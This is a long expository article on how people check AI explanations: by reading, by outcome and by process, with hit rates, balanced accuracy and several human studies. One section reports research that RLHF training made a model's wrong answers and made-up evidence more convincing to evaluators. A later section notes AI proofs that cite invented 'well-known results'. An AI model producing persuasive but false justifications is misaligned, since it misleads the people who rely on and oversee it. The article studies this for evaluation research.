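# Checking AI explanations by reading, by outcome and by process

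## What an AI explanation is and three ways to check it

When an AI system answers a question, it usually supplies text to support the answer, such as the working for a sum, the reasons for a recommendation or the proof of a theorem. An explanation is any such text, whether the system writes it before or after settling on the answer. People use explanations to decide whether to rely on answers they could not easily have produced themselves, so they need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Careful reading is one of several ways to do this.

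### What the reviewer has to go on

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before it gives an answer. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that the model writes after answering, for instance when a user asks the reason for a verdict. A written proof derives a stated claim from accepted assumptions. It is unusual because people usually know the claim from the start and want the explanation itself. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also studies highlights, which mark the input words that mattered most to a model's prediction. Highlights can show a reviewer where to look, but they contain no argument to check.

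Reviewers who use the leading commercial models generally get only a summary of the reasoning trace, or nothing. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace, a different model writes the summary, and many models omit the summary by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and supplies a summary only to developers who request one. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes similar summaries for the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models. Models that anyone can download are an exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host its gpt-oss models to return the raw trace unless the user opts out.

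Some summaries can be checked. Anthropic's sample summary, for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, is three lines of division that anyone can verify by hand. OpenAI's sample, for the capital of France, is mostly about tone (keep it brief, perhaps add a hint of the city's charm) and supports "Paris" only by calling it well known. In both cases, the summary may leave out mistakes that were in the trace or introduce new ones.

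### Three ways of checking

Suppose someone asks a model to simplify 16/64, and the model replies that the sixes cancel, leaving 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is nonsense because cancelling removes a factor that the top and bottom share, and 6 is not a factor of either number. The digit 6 stands for six in 16 and for sixty in 64.

Reading alone means judging the explanation from its text, without running anything, looking anything up or redoing the work. The reader takes in the question, the answer and the explanation, and accepts or rejects them as a whole. A careful reader who remembers what cancelling is for will reject this one, but readers are not always careful. In the foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from a book by Haim Shapira, who once simplified 16/64 this way while teaching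 probability to engineering students. For more than a minute, nobody commented. According to Ekhad's web page for the paper, one student eventually objected. This is a second-hand anecdote about a single class, and some students may have noticed and kept quiet, but engineering students surely knew how to reduce a fraction.

Outcome-based checking tests only the model's final answer. The checker compares the answer with something such as an answer key, a set of tests for a program, or the event that a forecast was about, and returns a pass or a fail. It ignores the explanation, so a marker with an answer key passes "cancel the sixes" if the final answer is right. The method is attractive because it takes little effort. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used grade-school problems whose answers are all whole numbers,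 so a computer could mark them by matching strings of characters.

In process-based checking, the checker takes the question and the explanation, divided into steps, and judges each step leading to the result. The step "Cancel the sixes" fails this check, whatever comes after it. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that someone would have to undo before reaching the correct solution. Every step before that mistake counted as correct, and every step from it onwards counted as incorrect. This saves labour, and annotators don't have to decide whether a correct deduction from an earlier mistake is itself correct.

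Arithmetic is easier to check than many other kinds of reasoning. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) applies the same idea to reasoning about documents, where a step can go wrong by attaching a fact to the wrong person or by treating a sufficient condition as a necessary one. The checker receives the source documents, the question and the trace. It reports whether the documents support each step, directly or through a valid deduction. When a step fails, it also gives the type of error and briefly describes what went wrong.

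Reading an explanation line by line is close to process-based checking, but a process-based checker must give a verdict on every step and may redo a calculation or open a source to reach it. Asking the checker to identify the faulty step also makes it harder to be right by luck, because a checker can correctly reject an explanation through flawed reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that language models do very well at guessing whether a proof is correct, but significantly worse when they have to justify the verdict in detail.

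The words "process" and "outcome" come from debates about how to build and train AI systems. In 2022, the research group Ought described a spectrum from systems whose reasoning steps people supervise directly to systems that developers optimise for final results. In one of its examples, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well, even though they had no record of near-identical telescopes. Process-based checking can therefore start before there is any outcome.

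### Right answers with flawed reasoning

An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it sound or flawed. Cancelling digits supplies both of the flawed cases.

| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 16/64: divide top and bottom by 16, giving 1/4 | 16/64: cancel the sixes, giving 1/4 |
| Wrong answer | Impossible if the premises are true | 12/24: cancel the twos, giving 1/4 instead of 1/2 |

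The corner is empty because a valid step cannot lead from true statements to a false one. If the premises are true and every step is valid, each step yields another true statement, including the final answer. A model that misreads 16/64 as 16/46 can correctly reduce that to 8/23 and still get the question wrong, because it started from a false premise.

The main limitation of checking explanations by outcome is that a wrong answer proves there is a flaw without showing where it is, while a right answer proves nothing about the reasoning.

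Good reasoning from true facts guarantees a true conclusion only when the reasoning is deductive. A forecaster who reasons well from true facts to a 90% chance of rain will still see some dry days. Pham and colleagues also found traces that ended in a wrong answer even though the documents supported every step. This can happen because a document is mistaken, or because the steps answer a slightly different question from the one asked.

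A second problem can expose the digit-cancelling method even though the first could not. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists the only four proper fractions with a two-digit top and bottom for which the method works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. There are 360 such fractions that have no zeros and repeat the second digit of the top as the first digit of the bottom, so the method fails on 356 of them. A marker who set one more problem of this kind at random would almost certainly catch the method if the model used it again.

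Models do produce right answers with flawed reasoning. Uesato and colleagues reported reasoning errors separately from final-answer errors because bad reasoning is easy to filter out when it ends in a wrong answer, but much harder when the answer is right. Among the correct answers of the best earlier system they compared against, 14.0% had at least one wrong step. They reduced this to 3.4%. Both figures are for 2022 models on grade-school math. Pham and colleagues started with traces that contained at least one unsupported step and found that 49.5% of them still reached the right answer. They had deliberately picked traces on which AI judges disagreed, so this figure is for hard cases and isn't a general rate.

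### Measuring a checker

A checker can fail by accepting a flawed explanation or by rejecting a sound one, so we need two numbers to describe its performance. The hit rate is the share of flawed explanations that the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound explanations that it flags. The hit rate isn't enough on its own, because a checker that rejects every explanation has a perfect hit rate but doesn't separate flawed explanations from sound ones.

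Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of sound explanations that the checker passes. Random guessing scores 50%, whatever share of explanations the reviewer flags. For example, a reviewer who flags 30% at random will flag 30% of the flawed explanations and pass 70% of the sound ones, which averages to 50%. Plain accuracy is more misleading. If 95% of explanations are sound, a reviewer who accepts everything is right 95% of the time without catching any flawed ones.

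Medicine has long used these measures under the names sensitivity (the hit rate) and specificity (the share of healthy people a test clears). *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) describes a screening test for prostate cancer that flagged 489 of 499 men who had clinically significant cancer, a hit rate of 98%. The test also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it, so its balanced accuracy was only 57%.

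An answer key can be scored on the same scale. It detects flawed reasoning only when the explanation ends in a wrong answer, so its hit rate on the hard traces in GRACE is about half.

Someone who relies on a reviewer usually wants to know something else: given that the reviewer accepted this explanation, how likely is it to be sound? That depends on how many flawed explanations there were to begin with. Write e for the share of explanations that are flawed, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Sound explanations that the reviewer accepts make up (1 − e)(1 − f) of the total, and flawed ones that slip through make up e(1 − h). The chance that an accepted explanation is sound is therefore

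(1 − e)(1 − f) / [(1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − h)]

Monaghan and colleagues give the same formula in medical terms, as the negative predictive value, which is the chance that a patient with a negative test does not have the disease.

Suppose a hypothetical reviewer catches 60% of flawed explanations and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. The reviewer checks 1,000 explanations from a poor model, 50% of them flawed, and 1,000 from a good model, 5% of them flawed.

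| Of 1,000 explanations | e = 0.5 | e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed and flagged | 300 | 30 |
| Flawed but accepted | 200 | 20 |
| Sound but flagged | 100 | 190 |
| Sound and accepted | 400 | 760 |
| Chance that an accepted explanation is sound | 66.7% | 97.4% |

The reviewer's balanced accuracy is 70% in both columns. With the poor model, 50% of explanations are sound before review and 66.7% of accepted explanations are sound after it. This is a real improvement, though a third of accepted explanations are still flawed. With the good model, review raises the share from 95% to 97.4%, a gain of 2.4 percentage points, and the reviewer raises more than six false alarms for every flaw caught. A high share of sound explanations among those accepted may therefore reflect the model's quality more than the reviewer's skill.

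The calculation treats the rates h and f as fixed properties of the reviewer. Monaghan and colleagues call this a fair assumption for most purposes but note that the rates can shift in practice. The assumption is probably less safe for people than for blood tests, because a reviewer who sees only one flaw a week may stop looking as hard.

### A correct argument and an accurate report

A "good" explanation can mean one whose argument is correct, so that the steps support the answer, or one that reports what actually produced the answer. Researchers call the second property faithfulness.

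An explanation can be a correct argument without being an accurate report of how the model reached its answer, and vice versa. A model might have memorised 16/64 = 1/4 from its training data and then write "divide top and bottom by 16". Another model might really cancel the sixes and say so, which is an accurate report of an invalid argument. Pham and colleagues draw a similar line for reasoning about documents, where a step can reflect the model's internal reasoning but contradict the source, or agree with the source but misreport the reasoning. Sun adds a third property, plausibility, meaning that an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people, and warns that a readable, persuasive explanation may still not match how the model reached its decision.

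Which question matters depends on what the reviewer wants to know. Someone who only needs the value of 16/64 can just check the division by 16, regardless of where the model got the idea. Similarly, if every step of a proof holds, the theorem is true, however the model came up with the proof. But someone who wants to know whether the model will also get 12/24 right has to find out which method it actually used, and a correct written argument doesn't show that.

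## How many errors people find by reading

To measure how many flaws readers catch, researchers need to know where the flaws are. They either add flaws to some sound explanations, or collect explanations for answers they know to be right or wrong and count how many wrong answers people accept. Most of these experiments use paid participants who read online for a few minutes. Readers usually do better than guessing, but often not by much.

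### Finding a planted error

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people in the United States one AI explanation each. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, an AI system's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

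The researchers began with reasoning from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, after a second model and two human annotators had checked it for errors. To create an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed the text around the gap. To create a contradiction, they reversed the claim in one sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier sentence. To create an invented detail, they added something plausible that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. A control group read explanations with no inserted errors.

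| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Balanced accuracy | Chance that an accepted explanation is sound, if half are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 15.5% | | |
| Omitted step | 39.4% | 62% | 58% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 77% | 73% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 75% | 71% |

The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates, using the formulas for balanced accuracy and for accepted explanations, with a false-alarm rate of 15.5%. If half of the explanations in a batch have a step missing, 58% of those a reader accepts are sound, compared with 50% of the whole batch. If only 5% have a step missing, 96.4% of the accepted explanations are sound, compared with 95% of the whole batch.

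Omissions are probably harder to find because the reader has to work out what the argument needs and then notice that it is missing. A reader can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture.

Some of the omissions may also not have been flaws, since people leave out premises all the time. "She read her sister's diary, so she did something wrong" assumes that the sister hadn't given permission, and most readers would fill that in without thinking. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have considered the deleted step too obvious to mention. If so, 39% understates how often readers notice a gap that matters. Still, omissions were the most common of the three error types in unaltered reasoning from six AI models, so readers seem to be weakest on the kind of error they would encounter most often.

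The wording of the question may explain part of the result. When the researchers gave an AI judge the same general question as the participants, it found 31% of omissions. When they gave it definitions of the three error types, it found 79%, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. When they told it to look for missing premises, it found 90%, but its false-alarm rate rose to 50%. They did not try these instructions on people, so it's unclear whether they would help human readers as much.

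### Agreeing with the verdict

Half of the verdicts in the experiment matched the labels in MORALISE, the collection of moral scenarios that Park and colleagues used, and half contradicted them. The labels record a consensus among annotators, so "correct" here means only that a verdict matches it. Participants mostly shared that consensus, rating their agreement on undamaged explanations at 5.86 out of 7 for correct verdicts and 2.54 for incorrect ones.

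| Readers who reported an error | Correct verdict | Incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 4% | 27% |
| Omitted step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Disagreeing with the verdict made readers more willing to report an error but barely changed how well they told damaged reasoning from undamaged reasoning. When the verdict was wrong, they found many more of the errors but also raised far more false alarms. Balanced accuracy for contradictions was 75.5% with a correct verdict and 77.5% with an incorrect one. For omissions, it fell slightly, from 63.5% to 60.5%.

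Readers report the fewest errors when an explanation reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, and checking against an answer key catches none of these cases. When the verdict was correct, readers missed 69% of omissions, 45% of contradictions and 49% of invented details.

Tone had a smaller effect. Park and colleagues randomly gave each explanation hedged wording ("might", "perhaps"), neutral wording or confident wording ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Readers reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These percentages seem to include undamaged explanations, because the average for the three damaged types alone is about 58%. Some of the drop could therefore be due to fewer false alarms, although the researchers report that the effect was largest for omissions. Tone barely changed how much people agreed with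 the verdict or said they trusted the system.

Participants who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who read an undamaged explanation (3.12 and 3.23 out of 7). Those who reported the error rated their trust at 1.99. Researchers can't randomly assign people to notice an error, so this comparison doesn't establish that noticing caused the distrust. People who already distrusted the system may have read more suspiciously.

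### Deciding whether to believe an answer

Outside experiments, people usually want to know whether to believe an answer, and rarely ask whether the reasoning contains an error. The useful test of whether an explanation helps them decide is to compare people who read it with people who see only the answer.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) made this comparison in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, a study of 125 high-school graduates. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The researchers wanted readers who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve most of the problems themselves.

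They divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw something different: the raw reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1, the model that had produced the answers; a summary of that trace; a post-hoc explanation arguing that the answer was right; or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
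|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The abstract describes traces and post-hoc explanations as "persuasive but not informative" and reports that they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The table gives little support to that claim for traces. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The claim fits one-sided explanations somewhat better because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 percentage points, although they raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6.

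People shown the two-sided explanation had the lowest rate of accepting wrong answers. The idea behind it is sensible, because a reader who can't find the weak point alone may recognise it when someone else raises it. Palod and colleagues also call it the only explanation that genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but readers of the raw trace made just as many correct judgements, and readers of the summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group with no explanation.

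The groups were too small to support a firm conclusion. Each made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is roughly seven percentage points, even before accounting for the same person making several judgements. The gap between no explanation and a two-sided explanation is 7.3 points, or about one standard error. People shown a trace accepted more right answers, and that difference is about two standard errors, which is better evidence but still not strong.

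Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the raw trace helpful. They rated it helpful in 56.5% of cases, and in those cases they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. One-sided explanations were rated most favourably. In 83.0% of responses, participants called them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written them afterwards.

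Knowing the subject seems to have mattered more than any of the explanations. Without an explanation, participants who said they immediately knew the answer judged correctly 80% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who said they could not solve the problem. The second group's accuracy was 58.9% with a trace, 57.0% with a summary, 56.7% with a two-sided explanation and 51.2% with a one-sided one. These subgroups are smaller still, so the differences between explanations may be noise.

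### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A larger experiment found a similar pattern for one-sided explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI system, Theta, which was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

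| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only an answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. The overall rates are therefore unrepresentative, and the differences between the rows are more useful.

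Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6. In both this experiment and the one by Palod and colleagues, a one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones, at least in the raw figures. The explanations did lead people to accept more wrong answers, but it would be an exaggeration to conclude that people believe anything with an explanation attached.

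Participants' ratings of the explanations were less encouraging, because they didn't reflect whether the justification was sound. On a seven-point scale for how well the response justified the answer, right answers with explanations averaged 5.52 and wrong answers with explanations averaged 5.51.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Brazil had more than two thirds of South America's population, but the figures given were about 213 million people for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, or roughly half. Such contradictions helped participants reject wrong answers, but participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

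This looks much worse than the 69% of readers who reported a contradiction in the study of moral judgements. Part of the reason may be that Park and colleagues asked directly about errors, whereas Kim and colleagues asked people to answer a question. Someone can notice that two numbers contradict each other and still think the answer is right. The comparison also rests on only three questions, which may differ from the other nine in ways unrelated to contradictions.

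When there was no explanation, sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points. Opening a source goes beyond reading alone, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong and sources were available, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, which is not always true of links that AI systems supply.

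### Text trained to win approval

Developers often use human ratings to train the models that write explanations. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters reward arguments that sound right, the trained model could produce arguments that sound right even when they are wrong.

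Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people approve a model's wrong answers to questions about long texts, mostly stories. They hired 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions, gave them three minutes with the text, and asked them to judge the model's answer and its supporting argument. RLHF did not make the model better at answering the questions, but it raised the share of wrong answers that the evaluators approved from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a second version of the training, which used general ratings of chatbot replies, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

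The arguments had changed in ways that would make their flaws harder to catch by reading. Before the extra training, the model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. Wen and colleagues found a similar rise for computer programs. Evaluators approved 29.6% of wrong programs before the training and 47.9% after it, although these evaluators had ten minutes and could run the programs as well as read them.

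Other researchers have cited this as a case of ordinary training producing misleading text. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the training was unusual. The software had cut each story to about a tenth of the average length, so in 86–88% of examples the model couldn't have determined the right answer. The model that supplied the ratings wasn't given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check whether it was true.

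Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general ratings, using full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original. They did not fully isolate the cause. When they used the newer model but still cut the stories short, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy disappeared. They did not retrain a model on the programming task.

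A reply from the original researchers accompanies *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that developers with limited computing power often cut inputs short, and that human raters in a hurry can't check long documents either. This may be true of some training, but their paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning the missing text.

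The critics did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators, so the original approval rates are still evidence about readers. Given the same three minutes, people missed many more errors when the text came from a model that had been rewarded in training for sounding convincing. However, the rates are only weak evidence that commercial training usually has this effect.

### How closely the experiments resemble real reading

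Participants in these studies had little time and little at stake. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people spent about a minute on each question that came without sources. Palod and colleagues expected the whole session to take 20 minutes and paid $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. A doctor or an engineer responsible for the consequences would presumably read more carefully.

The setting can greatly affect how often people check sources. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and those participants clicked on sources 63.8% of the time. In the online experiment, participants did so 25.8% of the time. The researcher's presence may have made the first group more diligent, so neither figure is clearly typical.

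Carelessness doesn't explain everything, though. Park and colleagues excluded anyone who finished in under a minute, and report that detection rates were stable when they left out fast responses. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, but still made more mistakes judging them.

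Some features of the experiments probably made errors easier to find than in ordinary use. Being asked "does the reasoning contain an error?" makes readers suspicious, and people using a chatbot at work don't get that reminder with every answer. In the two experiments on whether to believe an answer, half of the answers were wrong, so readers had more reason than usual to stay alert.

Planted errors are also artificial in that Park and colleagues aimed to put a single local fault into each explanation they damaged. Two annotators reviewed a sample of 120 and found the intended fault in 95.8% of them. Real explanations may contain several faults, which could make them easier to reject, or a subtler fault that nobody thought of planting. The finding that omissions are harder to spot than contradictions seems likely to hold more widely, but the 39% figure could easily be different for a legal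 argument or a medical recommendation.

### Expert readers

Experts also rely on quick impressions. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes a "smell" that experienced mathematicians notice in an argument before they have checked its steps. Judging by smell has worked reasonably well because mathematicians with poor intuition tend to leave superficial signs of trouble in their proofs. Mathematicians depend on it more as papers in some fields grow past a hundred pages and become burdensome to check line by line.

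A proof's appearance is weaker evidence that it is correct when an AI wrote it, because developers design AI systems to produce text that resembles correct human proofs. According to Klowden and Tao, an AI proof can look flawless and still contain a mistake as basic as claiming that all odd numbers are prime.

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on what happens when experts read closely. The benchmark has 77 research-level problems, each from a mathematician who works in the area. That mathematician grades each model's proof from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution) and marks which kinds of mistake it contains. Graders also see a sample solution, so they don't have to rely on the explanation alone.

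The researchers had several people independently grade answers to 18 of the questions to see how much the grades depended on the grader. This produced 144 pairs of grades. The two graders gave the same score in 56.2% of pairs and were within one point of each other in 89.6%. In the remaining 10.4% they were at least two points apart, so one might have seen a complete solution where the other saw only minor progress. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40.

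Excluding cases in which a grader was unsure, graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the proof contained incorrect logic. We would expect this gap if comparing a result with a known answer is easier than judging an argument.

The rate of agreement between graders puts an upper limit on their accuracy, but it doesn't give us a hit rate, because nobody established independently which proofs were flawed. When two people disagree about a yes-or-no question with a definite answer, exactly one of them is wrong. Graders disagreed in 33.3% of pairs, so they were wrong at least 16.7% of the time on average, and more often if they sometimes made the same mistake. That minimum is lower if some of them disagreed only about labels, with one calling a flaw a logical error and the other a conceptual misunderstanding.

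In some of the disagreements, the proof's second grader rejected it because it cited a theorem that the grader didn't know, although the theorem existed and applied. Schmitt and colleagues expect the people who wrote the problems to make this mistake less often, because they know their own areas better.

Readers can also accept a wrong proof. The benchmark's wrong proofs often contain a single unjustified assumption or false claim that makes the problem much easier to solve. It is usually worded confidently, for instance as a key step that follows from a "well-known result". Different models sometimes make the same error independently, so agreement between their proofs can falsely reassure a reader. An invented theorem can look just like a real one that the reader has never heard of, and even an expert has to look it up or prove it to tell the difference.

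## When reading an explanation can verify an answer

Some explanations contain everything a reader needs to check the answer. In their paper *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) consider a person who gets a recommendation from an AI system and then makes the final decision. They argue that an explanation improves the decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the recommendation is correct. On this view, an explanation can be clear, detailed and true to the model's reasoning and still not help.

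### Mazes and certificates

The main example is a maze. The AI says whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit. If it says only "yes", the person has to solve the maze or trust the answer. If it also draws a route, the person can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall. This takes time proportional to the length of the route, however many dead ends the maze has.

Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a certificate. Fok and Weld compare the maze with the problem of colouring a graph, a set of points with lines (edges) joining some of them. The task is to colour every point red, green or blue so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Finding a colouring probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the graph, but checking a proposed colouring means looking at each edge once. Mazes are much easier for a computer, which can search every square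 in time proportional to the number of squares, but for a person with a pencil, following a route is still far less work than finding one.

A drawn route can only prove that a maze has a solution. If the line crosses a wall, that route fails, but another might exist, so the person still has to search the maze. Proving that no route exists takes different evidence, such as an unbroken wall separating the entrance from the exit. A negative answer is harder to verify in graph colouring, because nobody knows a type of certificate that stays short for every graph with no valid colouring.

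The evidence also has to fit the question. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI names the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the route to that exit wouldn't help a person check the answer, because the person would know nothing about the other two exits. They expect that drawing the shortest route to each of the three would help. Even then, the person could confirm only that the routes were open, and would have to trust that each was the shortest to its exit.

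If people can verify its answers, even a poor adviser is useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies images correctly 10% of the time, with explanations that let people tell perfectly when it is right. A person who is right 80% of the time accepts the AI's correct answers and classifies the other images alone. If a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's, together they achieve

a + (1 − a)h

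which is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. This is better than either manages alone, which researchers call complementary performance. The formula assumes that the person does as well on the images the AI gets wrong as on the others. If both struggle with the same images, the gain is smaller.

### The evidence for the theory

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from 25 earlier papers by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people and AI together outperformed both.

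| | Complementary performance | Complementary performance, but also without the explanation | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not allow it | 0 | 3 | 21 |

This perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were public, and deciding whether an explanation "allows verification" takes judgement. The tasks also differed. Many of the 24 explanations in the bottom row listed the factors behind predictions that nobody could have verified in advance, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Two of the five successes let people question the AI, which may have helped in ways other than allowing verification.

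Comparing tasks that use the same type of explanation is more persuasive. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to verify where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to verify that the reviewer liked the film, because the reviewer may call it terrible in the next paragraph. Highlighting has led to complementary performance on mazes, but in sentiment analysis people did no better with it than with the AI's confidence score.

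Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive. Some participants saw an explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict, some saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw both. The table splits the claims by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right, even for participants who never saw that verdict.

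| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

People who saw only the explanation mostly adopted its verdict. They were quick, and about as accurate overall as people who read the passages (74% and 73%). But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. This is what the theory predicts for an explanation that readers can't verify.

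The last row fits the theory less well. These participants had an answer and the evidence to check it against, so under the theory they should have done better than ChatGPT, which was right on 78% of the claims. Their accuracy was about 77%, calculated by weighting the two figures in the row by ChatGPT's rate. Fok and Weld could reply that ten passages averaging 188 words each are not easy to check, and that the passages held all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims. That seems fair, but unless someone measures how easy verification is before the experiment, the theory's defenders can explain any failure by saying that verification was too hard.

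Si and colleagues also asked participants how they had decided. Among people who saw only an explanation and rejected a wrong one, the most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called it false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave details that confirmed both. When participants also had the passages, 63.5% of the reasons came from the passages. A reader with only the explanation can catch an answer that contradicts its own reasoning, but has much less evidence for rejecting a wrong explanation that is consistent.

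### Rewriting explanations for the checker

If verification matters most, developers could try to make traces easier to verify. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model divide its solutions to grade-school math problems into self-contained steps. Each step included its goal, premises and result, and readers could click to see which earlier steps it depended on. Eighty participants each checked four solutions, two right and two wrong, in either this format or the ordinary one.

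People rated the new format as easier to use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). But they judged only 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the ordinary format. That difference is about one standard error, so the new format may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Only 13 of the 37 people who used it caught at least one wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 who used the ordinary format. Length may explain the weaker results. The rewritten solutions were about three times as long, because a self-contained step has to repeat its context.

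Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, also found that the format people preferred was not the most effective. Fifty participants looked for planted errors in short solutions from OpenAI's GPT-5, shown in six formats. The most popular format stated a plan and then carried it out, but participants located only 57.1% of the errors with it, compared with 95.5% with a plain step-by-step trace. They also raised false alarms on 19.2% of sound solutions in the planned format, compared with 7.7% in the step-by-step format.

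Structure didn't always make errors harder to find, since people found 90.5% of them when the model had split the problem into smaller questions. The false-alarm rates rest on few judgements, with perhaps 25 sound solutions per format, so the gap between 7.7% and 19.2% is about three people. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could compare one solution with another. People reading a single explanation can't do that, so 95.5% is probably too optimistic for ordinary use.

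### Why omissions are hard to see

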